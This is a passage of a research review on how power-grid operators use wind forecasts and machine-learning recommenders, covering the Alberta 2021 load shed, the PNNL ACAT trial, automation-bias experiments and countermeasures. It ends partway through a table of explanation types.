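| 08:48 | Another unit, Keephills 2 (395 MW), trips |
| 08:53 | With wind down to about 200 MW, AESO orders 244 MW of demand disconnected |
| 09:05 | AESO reduces the cut to 147 MW |
| 09:19 | AESO cancels the cut |

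About 4,000 MW of gas-fired and other thermal plant was out of service, while the wind forecast for the morning, as it stood at midnight, was about 400 MW too high, so the wind forecast was not the main cause. The demand forecast had an average error of only 41 MW, or 0.4 percent.

A better wind forecast could have given AESO time to start another plant. Sheerness 1, a unit that was starting up that night, took about 14 hours to come online. Another large unit, Battle River 5, was not running that morning because its owner had not scheduled it. The Alberta MSA concluded that no customers would have lost power if AESO had been able to order the unit to start, as later rules allow, and it had responded.

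The forecast issued on 4 April was less accurate than the one issued on 2 April, so an operator who trusted the latest version would have been worse off. AESO's two reports on available supply also disagreed at midnight, when one gave the hour of the disconnection its best rating and the other gave it the second-worst.

The MSA's account covers the power supply more than the operators' reasoning. It shows that a forecast was wrong, but not whether anyone on shift trusted it too much.

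### Forecasting a range

A deterministic forecast gives a single number, so it looks the same whether the weather is settled or changeable. A probabilistic forecast gives a range of outcomes with the probability of each. Forecasters can produce one by running many weather forecasts with slightly different starting conditions or models and converting each into wind power. If 20 percent of the results fall below 1,500 MW, the 20th percentile is 1,500 MW.

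Such a forecast is calibrated if its percentages match observed frequencies over time. For example, actual output should fall below the 10th percentile about one time in ten.

Suppose an operator has to decide how much reserve to hold for 6 p.m. today. The other plants are scheduled on the assumption that wind will supply 3,000 MW, the middle of the forecast range. The table shows two possible days, ignoring plant failures and errors in the demand forecast.

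| Wind forecast for 18:00 | Unsettled day | Settled day |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 3,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| 10th percentile | 2,200 MW | 2,800 MW |
| 5th percentile | 1,900 MW | 2,700 MW |
| 1st percentile | 1,300 MW | 2,500 MW |
| Reserve that covers 95% of outcomes | 1,100 MW | 300 MW |

The right percentile depends on costs. If holding a megawatt in reserve for the hour costs €20 and being a megawatt short costs €400, another megawatt is worth holding as long as the chance of needing it exceeds 5 percent (20 ÷ 400). The operator should therefore hold 1,100 MW on the unsettled day and 300 MW on the settled one.

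The two days look identical to an operator who sees only the 3,000 MW figure. A fixed reserve of 700 MW, the average of what the two days need, would leave more than a one-in-ten chance of a shortage on the unsettled day and would be more than twice what the settled day needs.

If a shortage could mean disconnecting customers, its cost would be far higher, and the operator would want to cover 99 percent of outcomes or more. But rare outcomes are the hardest to estimate. With 75 weather forecasts, a common number in the experiments described below, the lowest 1 percent is less than one forecast.

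A range also helps operators decide when to act. Bessa (2022), in *Decision-making in energy markets under uncertainty*, gives the example of a substation that may be congested tomorrow. The grid company can pay now for customers or generators to be ready to adjust their demand or output, or wait for a better forecast and risk paying more. Bessa proposes a "meta-forecast", which predicts how uncertain the later forecasts will be. If the later forecasts are unlikely to narrow the range much, the company has less reason to wait.

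### Why many control rooms still use one number

Mago reported in 2023 that ERCOT received probabilistic forecasts for the next six hours but had yet to use them "in a meaningful way". Operators partly make up for this by following procedures that combine a single forecast with a margin for typical errors. By 2025, according to Butler, ERCOT was feeding probabilistic forecasts into a new statistical model of large flexible loads but had not yet added that model to its operations tools.

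Software is part of the reason. In *How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty*, Möhrlen, Giebel and colleagues (2022) explain that energy management systems, the main software in control rooms, take one value for each input and cannot simulate a range of outcomes. Someone has to reduce the range to one number before a grid study can use it. They also blame a lack of knowledge about how to use uncertainty in decisions. In slides from 2024, the German Aerospace Center (DLR) describes companies in the power sector as hesitant to change their decision processes.

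Warnings are another way to present probabilities. Möhrlen (2021), in *Communicating warnings for extreme events*, describes a system that alerts a transmission system operator (TSO) when high winds may force many turbines to shut down. The users needed the information as both text and graphics. Möhrlen advises designers to agree with users beforehand on how to handle false alarms, and not to send too many warnings. The paper is a developer's account of her own system and gives no figures on how users responded.

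### Do people decide better with a range?

Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa ran an experimental game in 2020 in which participants chose whether to sell all or half of an offshore wind farm's expected output a day ahead. Participants knew that the turbines might shut down in winds of around 25 metres per second.

| | Shutdown | No shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Sell 100% | −5,000 | +5,000 |
| Sell 50% | 0 | +2,500 |

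If *p* is the probability of a shutdown, selling everything earns 5,000 − 10,000*p* on average, and selling half earns 2,500 − 2,500*p*. Selling half therefore earns more on average when *p* is above one third. The single-number forecasts didn't include this probability, but participants could estimate it from the range.

In each situation, participants first saw three single-number forecasts of wind power and one of wind speed, and made a choice. They then saw ranges based on 75 weather forecasts and could change their choice. Bessa reports results for 12 situations and 105 people from the energy industry. The 2022 paper by Möhrlen and colleagues reports 20 situations and 120 participants.

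*How do Humans decide under Wind Power Forecast Uncertainty?* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and colleagues, 2021), a webinar on preliminary results, reports that participants changed 18 percent of their decisions when they saw forecast ranges, and 91 percent of participants changed at least one. In one situation, 48 percent changed their minds. Income was slightly higher with the ranges, and the spread of the middle half of final balances was about a third smaller. The smaller spread matters for a control room because different shifts should ideally make similar decisions from the same information. Afterwards, 93 percent of participants preferred some form of probabilistic forecast.

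The ranges didn't help equally in every situation. In one case, a narrow range made participants overconfident, and they wrongly concluded that there would be no shutdown. The first write-up, *Insight on Human Decision-making from Probabilistic Forecast Games and Experience* (Möhrlen, Fleischhut and Bessa, 2021), gives this as a reason to study how people judge thresholds within a range.

The design also makes it hard to say how much the ranges helped. Everyone saw them second, so some of the gain could have come from thinking about the problem twice. But people also tend to stick to their first choice, which could have hidden some of the benefit.

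A second experiment addressed this by showing the two kinds of forecast in separate, randomly ordered blocks of 20 cases each. Preliminary results from 50 participants suggested the same conclusion. But both experiments were about trading, and participants had no grid to secure or alarms to handle. The results support using ranges in energy decisions generally, but are only indirect evidence about operators.

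### Why did forecasts come before proposed actions?

One possible reason is frequent feedback. Operators can check an hourly forecast against 24 measured outcomes a day, and a five-minute forecast against 288. A congestion recommender may make only a few proposals a week, and if the operator rejects one, nobody sees how it would have turned out.

Operators can compare past forecasts with what happened and learn which supplier tends to miss and in what weather. This track record may explain why control rooms adopted forecasts before tools that recommend actions, even though operators can check a recommended action beforehand by simulating it.

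Control rooms have been slow to adopt probabilistic forecasts, possibly because their errors are much harder to see. Measurements arrive just as often as for other forecasts, but a single outcome below the 10th percentile doesn't prove a probabilistic forecast wrong. The limits of existing software could explain the slow adoption equally well.

Operators probably also use forecasts because they are easy to correct. ERCOT's operators can change the supplier, widen the margin or request an override, and still use the rest of the plan. By contrast, an operator who doubts one step in a proposed switching sequence may have to work out the whole sequence again. ERCOT's procedures show that operators have these options, but not that the options led them to use forecasts. ERCOT may have added the options because operators already depended on forecasts.

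Another explanation, at least as plausible, is that a forecast gives operators information they cannot work out themselves, such as tomorrow's wind output for hundreds of turbines. A recommender competes with their skill, because experienced operators can often think of a remedy for an overload themselves.

Operators also had limited choice about using the forecasts. Since 2017, ERCOT has automatically put the latest wind and solar forecasts into the plans that its studies use. Routine use is therefore good evidence that operators rely on the forecasts, but not necessarily that they trust them.

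## Why do operators set recommendations aside?

Operators rarely have an alternative to a wind forecast, but they can ignore a recommended action and work out their own. The most detailed record of someone doing so comes from the trial of ACAT, the early recommender for contingency analysis, at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) in the United States. Only one person took part, so the trial can show how a recommender loses a user's confidence but not how common this is.

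Two papers describe the same trial. Wenskovitch and colleagues used it to demonstrate their methods, while *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) concentrates on usability. The usability paper mentions six scenarios, but it reports lower trust in ACAT in five and discusses two exceptions. The total of seven matches the full list in the methods paper.

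### How PNNL tested ACAT

ACAT proposes ways to remove the limit violations that contingency analysis finds. Its developers simulated one grid under many combinations of demand and generation, ran contingency analysis on each, and trained a neural network on the results. For a new violation, an algorithm compares the grid's current state with known stable states and builds a sequence of actions to remove the violation. The neural network then checks whether those actions would cause new violations. ACAT displays the proposal as text on a large monitor.

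This was a prototype, at level 3 on the nine-level technology readiness scale. It could handle only the loss of a line or transformer on a single grid whose connections never changed.

The participant was a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems. He had worked for several utilities and had experience in control-room operations, but he was not an operator on shift. He worked in PNNL's replica control room, which has 16 consoles and a wall of 40 monitors. He used two adjacent consoles, one representing the live grid and the other for trying out solutions, and had a paper manual of operating procedures. The test grid was the IEEE 118-bus system, in which each bus, or junction, has a number.

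After a training session, he worked through the scenarios in trials of roughly ten minutes, some with ACAT and some without. He never saw a scenario twice on the same day, and he could ignore the proposals. The table compares his first run without ACAT to his run with it, using the action penalties from the live grid.

| Scenario | First attempt | Seconds without ACAT | Seconds with ACAT | Penalty without ACAT | Penalty with ACAT |
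|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy: high voltage, north | Without ACAT | 591 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Easy: high voltage, west | Not reported | 462 | 103 | 77 | 296 |
| Easy: overloaded lines | With ACAT | 417 | 630 | 568 | 491 |
| Medium: overloads after losing a transformer | Without ACAT | 468 | 918 | 369 | 182 |
| Medium: risk of voltage collapse after losing a line | With ACAT | 605 | 721 | 448 | 592 |
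| Medium: voltage collapse after losing a transformer | With ACAT | 289 | 148 | 203 | 370 |
| Hard: possible blackout | With ACAT | 560 | 746 | 565 | 876 |

He was slower with ACAT in four of the seven scenarios, but ACAT's effect on completion time was not statistically significant (p = 0.69). This is weak evidence that ACAT made no difference, because only a very large effect would have been significant in so few runs. In three of the four slower scenarios, he had ACAT on his first attempt, so he already knew the problem when he solved it without the tool. He also often disregarded ACAT's proposals, so he was in practice working without the tool in some of the runs counted as using it.

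The penalties are just as hard to interpret. They were higher with ACAT in four scenarios, but in one of these, the high-voltage problem in the west, he received the same penalty of 296 when he repeated the scenario without the tool.

The heart data indicated a higher workload with ACAT in three of the six scenarios that had enough data, and a lower workload in one. The other two were less clear. The count of three is uncertain because the methods paper includes the hard scenario in it but later describes that scenario's heart data as similar in both conditions. Averaged over all trials, the extra workload came early on. Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that the operator distrusted the proposals and spent effort scrutinising them.

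### How he lost confidence

The engineer's average trust ratings for ACAT ranged from 1.7 to 2.3 out of 5. He rated the importance of the same qualities, such as reliability and understandability, between 3.0 and 4.0. ACAT evidently fell short on qualities he cared about, but the size of the gap means little because he was rating two different things, whether the tool was reliable and whether reliability mattered. His ratings of the operating procedures are a better comparison, and they averaged between 3.0 and 3.3 in the five scenarios where he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every measure.

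In the first trial, he rated the tool's reliability, competence and understandability about as highly as those of the procedures, so he doesn't seem to have dismissed it in advance. These ratings dropped quickly over the next trials and then settled. His faith in ACAT and attachment to it started very low and rose slightly.

The second trial was the hard scenario, in which the simulator's contingency analysis failed to produce a solution. The operator had only the manual and ACAT left, and he still rated the procedures much higher than ACAT. A recommender should have been especially useful here, but he had also lost his usual means of checking its proposals.

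In interviews, he gave several reasons for setting ACAT's proposals aside. One was that the proposals identified locations by bus number, whereas operators know substations by name. He would have had to translate each proposal before using it, and he said operators wouldn't have time for this in an emergency.

Many proposals also departed from normal practice. ACAT proposed load shedding (deliberately disconnecting customers) too often and raising generation too rarely. It never proposed starting idle power plants or switching lines, the latter possibly because the developers had trained it on a grid with fixed connections.

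This was far from the manual's procedure, which allowed load shedding only if the voltage might collapse and ruled it out for a milder drop to between 90 and 92 percent of normal. In one example, losing a line would reduce the voltage at a heavily loaded substation to 80 percent. The operator first looks for nearby equipment that can support the voltage, then asks the nearest available generator to start, and sheds load only if the voltage would still be too low. The engineer completed all seven scenarios without shedding load, though he left a limit violated in a few runs.

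He also said that he hadn't seen enough of ACAT to judge its reliability. That can't be the whole explanation, because the manual and the test grid were new to him too, yet he trusted the procedures more. The procedures probably resembled what he knew from his years at utilities. Wenskovitch and colleagues acknowledge that ACAT was biased towards actions that didn't match the procedures, and conclude that making it more transparent might not be enough to build trust unless its performance also improves.

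### Was this under-reliance or sound judgement?

If ACAT's advice was poor, the engineer was doing his job well by setting it aside. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), a study that observed and interviewed UK air traffic controllers, describes this as a skill. It found that controllers continually refine their judgement of how far they can trust each tool. Their work differs from grid operation, but they also have to decide quickly whether to trust what a screen shows.

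Some results suggest that the engineer was right to be wary. Anderson and colleagues tested what appears to be the same tool on the same grid, possibly in the same trials, although they refer to more than one participant. In 83 percent of scenarios, a person working with the tool had a lower penalty for continuous adjustments, such as changes in generation, than the tool alone. Copying the tool's proposals would therefore usually have meant a larger intervention, but the penalty doesn't show whether the intervention solved the problem. When people worked with the tool, their penalty was no higher than without it in 57 percent of scenarios. That is only slightly more than half, and it includes ties.

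Wenskovitch and colleagues argue that ACAT objectively helped in two scenarios, because the action penalties were lower with it. In one of these, the operator may have remembered his earlier solution. The overloaded-lines scenario is better evidence because he had ACAT on his first attempt. But if a proposal improved his solution, he must have used at least part of it. He would then have relied on ACAT despite his low trust in it, which is the opposite of under-reliance.

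The operator's confidence in his own judgement led to a worse result once. In the voltage-collapse scenario that began with a lost transformer, he had ACAT available and used the study console to find a plan that removed every violation. When he carried it out on the live grid, he left out one step, switching a reactor (a device that lowers voltage), because he was confident he didn't need it. This left a system penalty of 79, compared with 46 in his run without ACAT. Wenskovitch and colleagues don't report whether the omitted step came from ACAT. If it did, leaving it out was under-reliance.

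A better test would have operators write down a plan before they see the tool's proposal, which is the order used in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Researchers would then simulate the operator's first plan, the proposal and the operator's final plan from the same starting point. They would check whether each one removes the violations, keeps the grid N-1 secure and complies with the manual, and how much it costs. Operators who reject a proposal that beats their final plan have under-relied on the tool. The ACAT trial couldn't show whether operators did this because it compared separate runs on different days.

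Scoring an operator's reliance case by case wouldn't show whether ignoring the tool was a reasonable policy. Suppose the tool's proposal is better in 8 of 40 cases and the operator's own plan is better in the other 32. An operator who always ignores the tool under-relies on it eight times. But if operators can't quickly recognise those eight cases, ignoring the tool may still be the best choice.

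Much depends on how long it takes to check a proposal. If *c* is the time needed to interpret and check it, *s* the time needed to solve the problem unaided, and *p* the chance that the proposal is usable, then looking at the proposal first takes this long on average:

*c* + (1 − *p*) × *s*

A tool saves operators time on average only if the share of its proposals that are usable is greater than the time needed to check a proposal divided by the time needed to solve the problem without the tool. If checking takes 4 minutes and solving takes 8, more than half of the proposals must be usable. The engineer reported that interpreting ACAT's output took longer than implementing a solution without it. If interpreting the output also took longer than finding that solution, even flawless proposals couldn't have saved him time, although they could have led to better decisions.

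### What Nordic operators say about their tools

Fifteen operators at Nordic TSOs completed a questionnaire for Svensson's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. Their roles included balancing supply and demand, switching, analysing the grid's limits and overseeing the shift. *Operator perspectives and attitudes to evolving tasks and tools* (Svensson, Borell and Osvalder, 2026) also reports answers from 15 Nordic operators. They are very probably the same people, so the article doesn't enlarge the sample.

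The thesis gives percentages, which correspond to these numbers of people:

| Statement | Agree | Neither | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am satisfied with my current support tools | 4 | 2 | 9 |
| Support tools improve my job performance | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| I am optimistic about tools with more automation | 9 | 3 | 3 |
| More automation will make my tasks more efficient | 12 | 3 | 0 |

Of the 15 operators, nine were dissatisfied with their tools and 12 expected automation to make them more efficient, so at least six held both views. The operators complained mainly about the tools they had been given, and few opposed automation itself.

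Operators had practical reasons to want automation. Wind power has made the grid harder to balance, and the Nordic electricity market is moving from hourly to 15-minute trading periods. One balancing engineer wrote that operators couldn't repeat their current manual work every 15 minutes. The 2026 article also reports that operators see automation as essential, and links their hesitation to past experience with too many tools and outdated systems.

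In the thesis, operators wrote that they had too many tools, that some were very old, and that new ones often arrived without a proper introduction. One said that tools were usually not fully tested when they went into use and that training was sometimes "equal to learning by doing". Others complained that bugs took too long to fix and that they had little say in the final product.

These answers are about support tools and automation in general, so they don't show whether anyone had rejected a machine-learning recommendation. The response rate is unknown because contact people at the TSOs passed on the questionnaire and the TSOs don't disclose how many operators they employ. Operators with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

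### Distrust, poor fit and fear of losing skill

An operator who distrusts a tool expects its output to be wrong. One Nordic operator described the frustration when complicated systems "spit out the wrong answers", and thought people would accept more automation if it were more reliable. ACAT's frequent load shedding gave the engineer a similar reason to doubt it. Clearer screens wouldn't solve this problem and might make poor proposals easier to spot.

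Poor fit can keep operators from using a tool even when they believe its output. A proposal that uses bus numbers may be correct, but translating it adds work. A Nordic operator wrote that support tools were generally designed for a different power system and lacked good features for managing congestion. Extra work matters more when operators are already stretched. Fallon, Jefferson and Andersen (2022) surveyed 20 grid control-room operators for *An Analysis of Grid Operator Survey Responses*. The operators most often reported inexperience, high mental workload and fatigue as weaknesses during a shift. The survey covered sources of human error and didn't measure why operators reject tools, but a recommender whose output needs translating would add to the workload they described.

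Fear of losing skill could make operators reluctant to use even an accurate and convenient tool. Svensson cites Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation", which describes this loss of skill. Automation takes over routine work, but people still have to step in when it fails, and they may have had little recent practice. Of the 15 Nordic operators, one asked whether they would "keep the manual fallback procedures fresh". Another doubted that operators wanted to learn the skills that automation would require instead, such as fixing bugs and understanding algorithms.

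Svensson also interviewed 18 people from grid operation, hydropower, nuclear power and related fields, nine of whom had worked as operators. Many worried that automation would turn operators into passive observers. An interviewee from a TSO said that operators get much of their training by making decisions on the job, and would need more separate training if a computer made those decisions.

These are expectations. Neither study measured a loss of skill or showed operators rejecting good advice to stay in practice. An operator who did so on a quiet shift might accept a slightly worse decision to be ready for when the tool fails. A case-by-case score would count this as under-reliance, even if it made the control room safer in the long run.

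Researchers could separate these causes by changing one thing at a time. If ACAT's developers replaced the bus numbers with substation names and left the proposals unchanged, any increase in use would suggest that poor fit had been the problem. If they kept the bus numbers but removed every proposal that broke the manual's rules, an increase would suggest that the content had been the problem. Testing whether operators avoid the tool because they fear losing skill would take much longer. Researchers could give some operators regular practice without the tool and see whether they became more willing to use it on their other shifts.

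## Do operators follow recommendations that are wrong?

In simulated control rooms from other industries, usually between a fifth and a half of well-rested engineering students followed the first wrong diagnosis their software gave them, even though they could have checked it and had been told to. Nobody seems to have run the same test with grid operators.

### Commission, omission and complacency

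Acting on wrong advice is an error of commission. For example, a recommender uses a forecast that leaves out one power plant and proposes splitting a busbar. The operator orders the split without checking it, and the plant's output overloads a neighbouring line.

An error of omission is a failure to act because the tool gave no warning. Suppose a security assessment model flags four possible line failures as dangerous but misses a fifth because maintenance work has put the grid in a state unlike the model's training data. An operator who studies only the four flagged failures leaves the grid exposed to the fifth.

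Complacency means checking a tool too little because it usually works. An operator who used to compare the congestion forecast with live measurements every morning might stop after three months without a serious error. Skipping the check is complacent even on days when the forecast is right.

Automation bias can cause both kinds of error, because the operator relies on the tool's output instead of searching for information. An operator who checks all the available information but is misled by a bad forecast isn't showing automation bias.

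Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, describe how the bias could build up. Each correct recommendation raises trust and makes the last check look like wasted effort. The person checks a little less, nothing goes wrong, and so they check even less. A failure of the tool lowers trust and prompts more checking, and Manzey and colleagues expected one failure to outweigh many successes.

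Wrong advice may do more damage than missing advice. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) let participants in a process-control simulation get used to a faultless aid, then gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Accuracy fell in both groups, but much further with wrong advice. On the grid, missing advice could be more harmful than wrong advice, because operators may have no other sign that a tool has missed something.

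### What has the grid itself tested?

A brief search found no simulator experiment that gave grid operators deliberately wrong advice. The ACAT trial by Wenskovitch and colleagues can't show whether operators follow such advice, because it had only one participant, who often ignored the tool.

The closest evidence is a 2006 exercise in which PNNL and the simulator supplier AREVA T&D added faulty instrument readings and fake signals from hackers to a training simulator. Experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration, a US federal power agency, worked a simulated shift before and after a course on cyber threats. *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* (2006) reports that they troubleshot faster once they knew that data could be false, though their responses varied a lot. The article gives no scores or number of operators and mentions no comparison group, so practice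 alone could explain the improvement.

A recommender that uses false data will probably give bad advice. *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (2025), which deals with congestion management, notes that missing or erroneous data is common in real networks.

The medical study *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) shows how researchers could test directly whether operators follow wrong advice. It gave each participant 12 simulated AI recommendations about blood transfusions and neurosurgery, three of them deliberately wrong. The researchers put the errors in borderline cases to make them look realistic, and kept them few so that participants wouldn't dismiss the system. A grid version might propose a switching action that leaves one line at 104 percent of its limit after a failure, since operators would recognize a proposal that blacks out a town as wrong.

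Such a test also needs a group that gets no advice. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) asked pilots to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario the researchers expected pilots to prefer Faro, but the AI display favoured Casablanca, and all but one of the pilots who saw it chose Casablanca. Almost everyone in the group without AI made the same choice, so the result is not clear evidence of over-reliance.

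### The first wrong diagnosis

The experiments by Manzey and colleagues did have an unaided group. Participants supervised a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, keeping oxygen, pressure and other values within range. When a component failed, they had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. They could confirm most faults by checking two to four readings, each opened with a mouse click.

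In the first experiment, 56 engineering students worked in four groups of 14. Three groups had software that diagnosed each fault, and the researchers warned them to check every diagnosis because the software was not perfect. The software gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row and then a wrong one.

| What the software did | Wrong diagnoses of the critical fault |
|---|---|
| Gave a diagnosis | 6 of 14 |
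| Gave a diagnosis and listed the actions to take | 7 of 14 |
| Gave a diagnosis and carried out the actions once confirmed | 5 of 14 |
| Nothing (unaided group) | 1 of 14 |

The fault was not especially hard, since 13 of the 14 unaided students got it right. Having some participants carry out the actions themselves did not noticeably help, although the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. This result is uncomfortable for grid operation because the usual reassurance about a recommender is that the operator still decides.

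Earlier experiments that Manzey and colleagues review did find a difference. In one, pilots who received wrong advice about ice on their aircraft did worse than pilots without an aid, and the effect was stronger when the aid also recommended a response. The pilots followed the wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, so experienced professionals can also make this mistake.

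The software was still useful on average. With it, students diagnosed about 100 percent of the other faults correctly, compared with 91 percent in the unaided group. If people accept 43 percent of wrong diagnoses, as the three aided groups did overall, they would do better without the software only if it were wrong more than about one time in five. This estimate treats all mistakes as equally serious, but one bad switching order could do more harm than many small errors.

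Of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the software was wrong. Manzey and colleagues call this "looking but not seeing". Students who caught the error spent noticeably longer on each reading than they had before, presumably because the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual.

They tested this explanation in a second experiment by stopping the simulation right after the wrong diagnosis and asking participants what they had looked at. Of 88 students, 11 followed the software. Six had left out some of the readings. Five had opened them all, but four of those couldn't correctly report what they had seen. Three said that the nitrogen flow was normal, which would have fitted the software's diagnosis, when it was far too low. Only one student knew about the contradiction and followed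 the software anyway.

A record of which screens an operator opened is therefore weak evidence that the operator checked anything. An operator could also run a load-flow study out of habit and close the results without noticing the one power line above its limit.

### What one earlier failure changes

The second experiment also varied the students' experience with the software. Half of them saw a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The software then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before it failed at the end. Each group had 22 students.

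| Correct diagnoses before the final failure | No earlier failure: followed wrong advice | Earlier failure: followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

A single earlier software failure cut the error rate from 20 percent (9 of 44) to about 5 percent (2 of 44). All the students had been told that the software could be wrong, so the warning seems to have reduced errors much less than experiencing a failure did.

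The number of correct diagnoses made no significant difference. This is some evidence that people don't grow steadily more careless, but 20 correct diagnoses in about two hours are a poor guide to how people would treat a tool that has worked for a year.

After an early failure, students' trust dropped sharply and took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, but they didn't check less as it returned. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings over the session, compared with 92 percent for students who saw no early failure. A trust questionnaire given late in the session would not have shown most of this benefit.

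### Does a night shift make it worse?

Control rooms run all night, so operators may have to judge recommendations when they are tired. In an experiment with 32 engineering students using the same life-support simulation, tired students followed a wrong diagnosis less often. Each student worked one session during the day and another from 4 to 8 a.m., after more than 20 hours awake. Near the end of the second session, the software gave its first wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who saw it at night.

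At night the students opened 97 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent by day, and took about three seconds longer over each diagnosis. They seem to have known that they were impaired and compensated for it. The extra effort slowed their reactions in a side task and led them to rate their workload higher. Students whose software also carried out the repairs had particular trouble returning to manual work at night.

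This is weak evidence that night shifts protect operators from automation bias. The students stayed up for one night and had a fault every few minutes, whereas operators work nights regularly and may see nothing happen for hours. Extra checking also takes spare time, which a tired operator with several simultaneous alarms wouldn't have.

### AI advice in a formaldehyde plant

Participants in a simulated chemical plant were much less willing to follow their software. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios*, describe an experiment with 92 people, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, with a few university staff. After an hour of training, they handled three emergencies in a formaldehyde plant simulator. One of the four groups had AI suggestions as well as written procedures on screen.

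Many in that group followed the procedures and did not use the AI's suggestions. Some turned to the AI only when they realised they didn't have time for the full procedure. Others tried to follow both at once, thought the two conflicted, and gave up on the AI. A likely reason for the contrast with the life-support experiments is that these participants had a complete alternative to the AI.

*Analyzing State of Operators and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) compared groups with and without the suggestions, 47 people in all, apparently in the same experiment. Those with AI reacted faster, followed the prescribed actions more accurately and had fewer alarms, but were no better at recovering the plant. They also looked at the suggestions more than at the procedures, and scored lower on situation awareness (their grasp of what was happening in the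 plant). The abstract reports an increase in situation awareness, but the paper's own comparison of the groups contradicts this. The group without AI had better overall performance, but the paper defines this measure in two different ways, so the result is weak evidence.

The suggestions were meant to be optimal, so nobody had to reject a wrong one. Lower situation awareness would presumably make errors harder to spot, but that is a guess.

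### What carries over to the grid?

Grid operators can check advice better than the students could, because they can simulate a proposed action before taking it. An overload in the simulation results is harder to overlook than a raw reading that must be compared with another. Simulation should therefore prevent some errors of commission, if the operator runs it and the forecast behind it is sound.

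Whether operators run a contingency study of a new grid arrangement will depend on how much effort it takes. In the first life-support experiment, students made 98 percent of the necessary checks for the simplest faults but 91 percent for the most complicated ones, which required intervening in the system and watching the result. The group whose software carried out the repairs skipped these interventions most often. A contingency study resembles the more complicated checks.

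Colleagues may also catch errors. A typical grid control room has three to five dispatchers per shift, according to slides from the North American SynchroPhasor Initiative (NASPI, 2021). If two operators each had a 43 percent chance of accepting a wrong proposal and judged independently, both would accept it 18 percent of the time. But two people looking at the same screen and forecast don't judge independently, and each may assume that the other has checked. These experiments all tested people working alone, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

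Time pressure probably makes operators more likely to follow wrong recommendations. The participants in the formaldehyde study who used the AI only when they ran short of time relied on it when they were least able to check it. A grid operator dealing with an overload at 120 percent might do the same.

Grid operators also have fewer chances to learn from a tool's mistakes. In the life-support simulation, the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair order, so students soon noticed the mistake. Most of the failures that N-1 security guards against don't happen, so operators could use a flawed security model for months without seeing the kind of mistake that made the students careful. This seems the most serious reason to expect automation bias on the grid, even though operators know their system far better than the students knew theirs.

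### Countermeasures

#### Judging before seeing the advice

Amazu and colleagues recommend that control-room software withhold its suggestions at first, so that operators assess the situation themselves and open the advice only if they want it. The recommendation is reasonable, given that two sets of instructions confused people in their experiment, but they did not test it.

Withholding the system's output until the grid operator has thought of a remedy would suit proposed actions better than security warnings, because delaying a warning would defeat its purpose. The operator may also become attached to their first idea and reject a better proposal from the system.

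Designers have also proposed changing the advice itself. Leyli-abadi and colleagues expect over-reliance to fall if a tool shows several options instead of one, and Wickens and colleagues recommend that the tool indicate when its confidence is low.

#### Training with deliberate failures

Letting people experience a failure is the best-supported countermeasure here, because errors fell from 9 to 2 in the second life-support experiment. Trainers could easily do the same by replaying a past day on which the forecast was wrong and letting the recommender produce its bad proposal. They should vary the failures, because the students practised and were tested on wrong diagnoses, and there is no evidence that they would also have noticed a missing warning. The experiment also did not test whether the effect lasts beyond a single session.

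PNNL is developing some of this training for grid operators. *Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) describes a 12-hour course in critical thinking, with exercises in a simulated control room. Trainees practise identifying the assumptions behind their conclusions. Researchers plan to record which displays trainees open after an event and compare the sequence with an ideal one. This would reveal skipped checks, but not whether trainees noticed what was on the displays they opened. In a separate module on AI, trainees sort examples that a model classified correctly and incorrectly to learn where it tends to fail. Fallon reports no results yet for the course or the module.

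#### Practice without the tool

In the last block of the first life-support experiment, everyone worked by hand again. Students who had carried out the repairs themselves were better at keeping the oxygen level in range than at the start, while those whose software had carried out the repairs were slightly worse. Although the software had diagnosed faults for all three aided groups, they had become faster at diagnosing faults themselves, probably because they had kept checking its answers.

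People seem to have kept the skills they continued to use. A recommender leaves the switching order to the operator, so the skill most at risk is finding a remedy. Operators may lose that skill if they simply accept proposals instead of testing them and comparing them with their own ideas. The students used the software for only two hours, and Manzey and colleagues caution that the loss of skill could be greater in real work.

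None of these experiments tested whether regular practice without a tool prevents the loss or makes people better at catching wrong advice. It plausibly does both, since an operator who can still think of a remedy can compare it with the tool's proposal. A control room could try this with little effort by having each operator, once a week, solve one non-urgent congestion case before opening the recommender.

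## What explanations do operators ask for?

Operators can catch a bad proposal only if they have something to check it against. At TenneT, they mostly check proposals by running a simulation. They seem to most lack information about the cause of a problem, such as which power plant or change in weather led to an overload. Much of the research on explainable AI instead addresses how a model arrived at its output.

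### Six explanations for one recommendation

Suppose that at 10:00 the forecast shows that line A would reach 115 percent of its limit at 14:00 if neighbouring line B failed. The operator would normally split a busbar at the North substation, but a recommender proposes splitting one at South. The recommender's developers could add six kinds of explanation.

| Explanation | Operator's question | What the screen shows |
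|---|---|---|
| Simulated consequences | What happens to the loadings if I do this? | If line B fails, line A reaches 94 percent instead of 115. No single failure pushes any element higher than that. |
| Contrast | Why this and not my usual action? | Splitting North also relieves line A, but line C would reach 103 percent if line B failed. |
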